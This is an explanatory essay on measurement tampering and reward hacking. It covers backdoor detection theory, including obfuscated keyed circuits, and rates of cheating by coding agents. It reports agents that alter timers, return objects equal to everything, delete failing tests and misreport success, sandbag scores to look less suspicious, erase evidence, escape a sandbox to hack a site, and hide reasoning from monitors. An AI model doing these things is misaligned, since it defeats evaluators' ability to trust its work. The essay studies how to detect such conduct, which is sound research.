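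A predictor that forecasts human faces without distinguishing real people from pictures has a very weak understanding of what a face is. Engineers could try to define "knowledge", build detectors for tampering that the AI knows about, and separately verify that it understands its situation well enough to know when tampering happens. For instance, they could track how hard it is to get honest answers from the AI about events in the vault, and stop relying on it if this became much harder.

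They might also look for a kind of mechanical understanding that rules out cases like the Fermat test. A theft has a sequence of steps that a detailed model of the vault would have to follow, while primality is close to a bare fact. Christiano called this approach a vague catch-all. He also warned against using an undefined notion of knowledge to excuse a failure, since an AI that disempowers people without "knowing" it has still disempowered them.

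### Hints, keys and scrambled programs

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) later made parts of the question precise by asking whether a circuit (a network of simple logical operations) accepts two inputs "for the same reason". It argues that deductive arguments about the circuit's structure, unlike inductive ones, can answer such questions.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from February 2025, conjectures that a certain kind of surprising behaviour always has a structural explanation. It considers reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. A reversible circuit that takes 30 bits and returns 30 has about a million inputs ending in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of these inputs has about a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is about 1,024, and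 the probability of none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

Some circuits nevertheless have no such input. One example is a circuit that flips every bit, because it turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable hint of reasonable length, but that for 99% of random circuits, no hint would make it accept. It concerns a circuit's behaviour over all inputs, so it doesn't guarantee a test that separates two mechanisms on a single input.

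A defender may need a hint to detect a backdoor. The impossibility result by Christiano and colleagues starts with a program that uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. The attacker replaces the key with a damaged copy that works for every input except the trigger, stores the opposite answer for the trigger, and scrambles the program. Under the paper's cryptographic assumptions, the defender can then do only negligibly better than guessing whether an input is the trigger. With the original key, the defender could calculate the correct answer and compare it with the program's.

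The theorem shows that a fast test can exist even when nobody can derive it from the program. It doesn't show that tampering can be undetectable in this way, because tampering, unlike a backdoor, leaves the output unchanged. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes ordinary training as unlikely to produce the theorem's exact construction, but suggests that networks could become scrambled in a looser sense. A record of the training process might then serve as the key.

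Christiano and colleagues also give a less exotic example, found by Thomas Read. One formula takes 30 bits and returns 1 if the last two are both 1. A backdoored version also returns 1 if the first 29 bits are all 1, so the two disagree on a single input, the trigger. Read wrote the backdoored formula as a chain of small steps, each of which combines two values. On random inputs, every step receives each possible pair of values at least one time in eight, so a detector that checks the steps one by one finds nothing unusual on the trigger.

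An equivalent formula has a separate part that is active only when the first 29 bits are all 1. This happens for about one random input in 537 million, so the part's activity on the trigger stands out. A detector that first rewrote the formula this way could catch the backdoor, but no one knows a general method for finding the right rewriting.

For decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, no rewriting is necessary. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve an endpoint reached only after many tests. Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints. A random input reaches one at least 30 tests deep less than once in a million times, so a defender can flag any input that does. Christiano and colleagues prove that this works for trees of moderate size when all inputs are equally likely, and the check takes no longer than running the tree once.

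He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, study how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about how a whole network works. They compare two small networks with identical inputs and outputs, one with feedback loops and one without. Experiments on the inputs and outputs alone can never tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

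In larger tests on seven language models, they certified 220 of 223 claims about which internal parts carry certain information. These results suggest that mechanisms are often easy to tell apart once researchers can measure and alter the network's internals. But each experiment tested a claim the researchers had already stated. In Christiano's hard case, the owner can already record every number in the predictor but lacks a way to calculate from them whether the diamond is still there.

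## Coding agents that rewrite the test they are graded by

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Developers usually grade its work automatically, by running tests on its program or timing how fast the program runs. The tests and the timer often sit on the same computer as the agent's own files, so the agent may be able to change them. Someone who sees only the grade then can't tell whether it is real, like the guard who sees only the camera image. The models produce these fake grades themselves, whereas people assembled the fake positives in the diamond programs from templates.

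Researchers usually call this behaviour *reward hacking*, a broader term than measurement tampering. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this. Any reading of the free space would have been correct, so the agent did harm without faking a measurement. Published rates of reward hacking therefore include cases that are not measurement tampering.

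### A timer and an object that equals everything

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described an agent that had to make a program run faster but instead changed the timer so that the program appeared fast. METR found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see how the scoring worked, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks.

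Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studies a model that learned to cheat while training on real coding tasks. The researchers had first trained it on documents that described ways to cheat, such as writing a function that returns an object that equals whatever the test compares it to.

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds two numbers, and a test checks whether the result for 1 and 2 equals 3. Python lets programmers define what "equal" means for a new kind of object, so the model writes a function that ignores its inputs and returns an object that counts as equal to everything. The comparison with 3 succeeds, as would a comparison with 4. The test file is unchanged and the test report is the same as for a correct function, but anyone who reads the function can see that it doesn't add anything.

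### Accurate readings of the wrong thing

An agent can also make a program appear faster without altering the timer. Suppose a program needs nine seconds to build a table and one second to look up the answer, and the timer covers only one function. If the agent builds the table before that function starts, the timer accurately reads one second, but the whole program still takes ten.

*Overview* summarises the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model. It reports that the model moved computation outside a timed call in this way, which Anthropic had not seen its earlier models do. Mythos Preview also trained models on leaked test data, which produces a high accuracy score because the trained models have already seen the test.

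In one case, the model used leaked answers to train unfairly accurate models, then submitted a worse one "so as to appear less suspicious". This brought its score closer to those of honest attempts. For example, if honest attempts usually reach an accuracy between 70% and 80%, a score of 79% wouldn't stand out the way 99% would.

A simpler method is to delete the test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case from real use in which an agent had to update a set of tests after a change to a program. It couldn't get one of them to work, so it removed that test and reported that it had converted the tests. The remaining tests gave no sign of the problem, but the file had one fewer test, and the agent had mentioned the removal in its reasoning just before it wrote the report.

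### What else an investigator can check

A faked pass looks exactly like a real one, so a detector given only the pass mark can do no better than guessing, as with the diamond programs. The running time provides more information, because a clumsy fake might finish impossibly fast.

Tampering is much easier to detect in these cases than in the hardest version of the vault because investigators can read the agent's code, the commands it ran and often its reasoning, as well as its grade. The proof about exact fakes doesn't rule out using this kind of extra evidence. The equivalent in the vault would be a plan, written in plain English, to "hang a picture in front of the lens".

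Investigators can also test whether the score depends on the program by changing something that should affect the score and checking whether it does. Watermarks are used in a similar way in industrial plants.

| Tampering | Score | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Timer always gives a short time | fast | add a delay of one second and see whether the reading rises |
| Work moved outside the timed function | fast | time the whole run with a separate clock |
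| Object that equals everything | all tests pass | change an expected answer to a wrong one and see whether the test now fails |
| Model trained on the test data | high accuracy | use new test data |
| Failing test deleted | all tests pass | compare the list of tests with the original |

Each check targets a trick that somebody has already thought of, and no single check covers all five rows. For example, adding a delay inside the timed function would raise the reading in the second row by a full second, so the timer would seem to work normally.

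An agent may also destroy the evidence of how it got its score. METR's 2026 risk report includes a case, retold in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, in which an internal OpenAI model had to use specific software for a task. It got its result another way and added code to erase the evidence of its method. If the erasure had fully succeeded, an investigator would have had only the result to examine. METR's researchers don't think such models could yet hide misbehaviour on a large scale.

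### Tasks that catch cheating by design

Reading every run is slow, so evaluators often build tasks that make cheating easy to recognise. One method is to give the agent a task that can't be done as described. Any pass is then a false positive, and evaluators can identify it without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

*Reward Hacking*, from the same set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives these rates for impossible tasks:

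| Task | Prompt against hacking? | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | no | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | no | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems even when prompted not to hack. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where the agent can usually succeed honestly.

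Another method is to plant a *honeypot*, a tempting shortcut that the evaluators watch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that uses very hard hacking exercises, in which the agent must break into a target and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI hid a second flag in the infrastructure that ran the exercise. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none of its runs and retrieved the proper flag in 1.3% of them.

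OpenAI built this honeypot after a real incident. In July 2026, a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on honeypots resembling this evaluation, although its training penalises cheating elsewhere.

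The zero doesn't show that Astra always keeps to its task. When the UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking challenges in a simulation whose rules didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. After the institute explicitly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

Searching for the answer also differs somewhat from tampering. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models software problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database that stores that history, and then the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. If an agent finds and copies the official fix, the program works as the score indicates, but the score misrepresents the agent's ability to repair the program.

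In Gui's experiment, these attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, where even a few fakes can distort the scores. If an agent fakes a pass on 1% of all tasks, and honestly solves 50% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, fakes make up about 2% of its passes on easy tasks but half of its passes on hard ones.

### Rates in late 2026

Gray Swan published a comparison of current models in December 2026. As Faisal describes it, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

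| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Five repeats of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, so a rate of 0.8% is one run and 4.1% is about five. A difference of four runs could easily be due to chance. The gap between these models and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance.

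The two Claude models rank differently on another benchmark, which consists of honeypots. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Most of Fable's cheating came from just two environments. peralice calls the results very tentative because they took only a couple of days to produce.

Reported rates are lower in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. In some of those sessions the agent deleted or disabled tests, but in others it claimed approval that no reviewer had given.

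To estimate how often its models misbehave when its own staff use them, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with a simulator in place of the real tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Minor flags, which include reward hacking, fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. The monitor could therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would account for part of the fall.

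How often agents cheat can also depend on what they have seen others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

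The habit carried over to new problems with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

A smaller experiment had the opposite result. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. With no copies in 200 runs, a true rate much above 1.5% is unlikely for that project. Mawer attributes the difference to Vaid's agents knowing that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

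Anthropic's models have improved on several of these measures, but the company doesn't expect the trend to continue by itself. In an account of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

### Whether the models represented what they were doing

Some coding agents left direct evidence that they represented the tampering, unlike the Fermat test, which passes 561 with no sign that it is composite. The agent that deleted a failing test wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a test that was failing. Zhang also found agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them anyway.

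Asking the model afterwards gives less consistent evidence. METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating fitted what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. But when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). A denial is hard to interpret because the model may represent the cheating and give a false answer, as the human simulator does, or it may have no representation of having cheated.

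Changes in behaviour can help separate these possibilities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 falsifications, so the difference is not due to chance. Careless mistakes might also become rarer after a warning, so the result doesn't prove that the model represented the labels as false. When asked follow-up questions, though, the model sometimes repeated a false claim to a person or withheld a correction.

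The post on Fable 5.2 describes a similar change. In one honeypot, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. Because Fable 5.2 avoided the shortcut so selectively, something inside the model almost certainly differs between taking the shortcut and doing the task properly.

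Fable 5.2 also sometimes reported its own work falsely. The numbers it gave for its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to change what the solution did. Its account was so convincing that the graders that had marked these runs as cheating at first seemed faulty. The error was found only when someone compared the account with the code.

Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reason. *Overview* reports that Mythos Preview sometimes reasoned about graders without writing any of it down, which researchers found by examining the model's internals. In some of these cases, the model planted false variables to fool automated checks.

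Anthropic (2026) later released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a single model. The company Digital Applied (2026) summarised their system card, including results from training in coding environments where the risk of grader hacking was high. About 24% of the episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and the summary classes 6% as actively exploitative. The 24% is not a rate of tampering, since a model can be aware of a grader and still do the work.

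The same company reports a test in which each model had to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was more likely to describe a real bug as a design decision than to point it out.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to connect Mythos 5.2's internal states with its actions. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect a state to a concrete choice. For the state "this is a test", 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The judge infers the connection from the readings. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little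 or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour would change without awareness of being tested.

### Detecting reward hacking from activations

If a model represents its cheating internally without writing it down, a monitor might detect it from the activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tries to do this while the model is still writing its answer.

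The researchers train two *adapters* for one language model. These are small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour. They train one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. As the model writes, they record its activations at several layers for every *token*, a word or piece of a word. Sparse autoencoders then turn each set of activations into features, as in EleutherAI's experiments. A classifier uses these features to estimate, for each token, whether the answer involves reward hacking, and the monitor combines these estimates into one for the whole answer.

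The design produces plenty of examples of both kinds, but it has the same weakness as the experiments with Alice and Bob. The two adapters differ in everything they learned, including style, so a classifier might detect which adapter is running instead of detecting hacking. One could check this by giving the hacking adapter tasks that offer no shortcut, which a hacking detector should not flag.

Labelling each run by what the model did would also help, because the same model can hack in one run and work honestly in the next. *hacktrace* (2026) uses behaviour to train a detector of reward hacking during code generation.

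*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead keeps the solutions fixed and studies how the model's internal assessment of them changes during training. Each solution has a *proxy reward*, the score from the imperfect grader, and a *gold reward*, which represents its true quality. The researchers have every saved version of the model assess the same set of solutions, and they train probes on its activations. One probe is meant to detect an assessment of whether the solution is correct, another a prediction of the proxy reward, and a third reasoning about how to exploit the grader.

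The set is fixed because a model's own solutions change as it trains. A probe that read activations while the model wrote new code could detect whichever trick that version of the model used most often.

This arrangement can address the problem posed by the Fermat test. If a model distinguishes correct solutions from those that merely score well, the probes should disagree about the solutions that fool the grader:

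| Solution | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Probe for correctness | Probe for proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | high | high | high | high |
| Fools the grader | high | low | low | high |
| Ordinary failure | low | low | low | low |

If both probes gave high readings in the middle row, that would suggest either that the model doesn't represent the difference or that the probes failed to find it. Even clear disagreement between the probes would show only that the model can recognise a fake when asked to assess one. It might not do so while writing its own code.

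A practical detector would also have to recognise kinds of hack that were absent from its training data. The monitoring study uses separate parts of its data for the autoencoders, the classifier and the evaluation, so that no example appears in more than one. The same trick could still appear in several parts. A harder test would train the detector on functions that return an object equal to everything, then measure its AUROC on agents that alter a timer. If the detector still worked, it would have learned something the two tricks share, even though their code has almost nothing in common.
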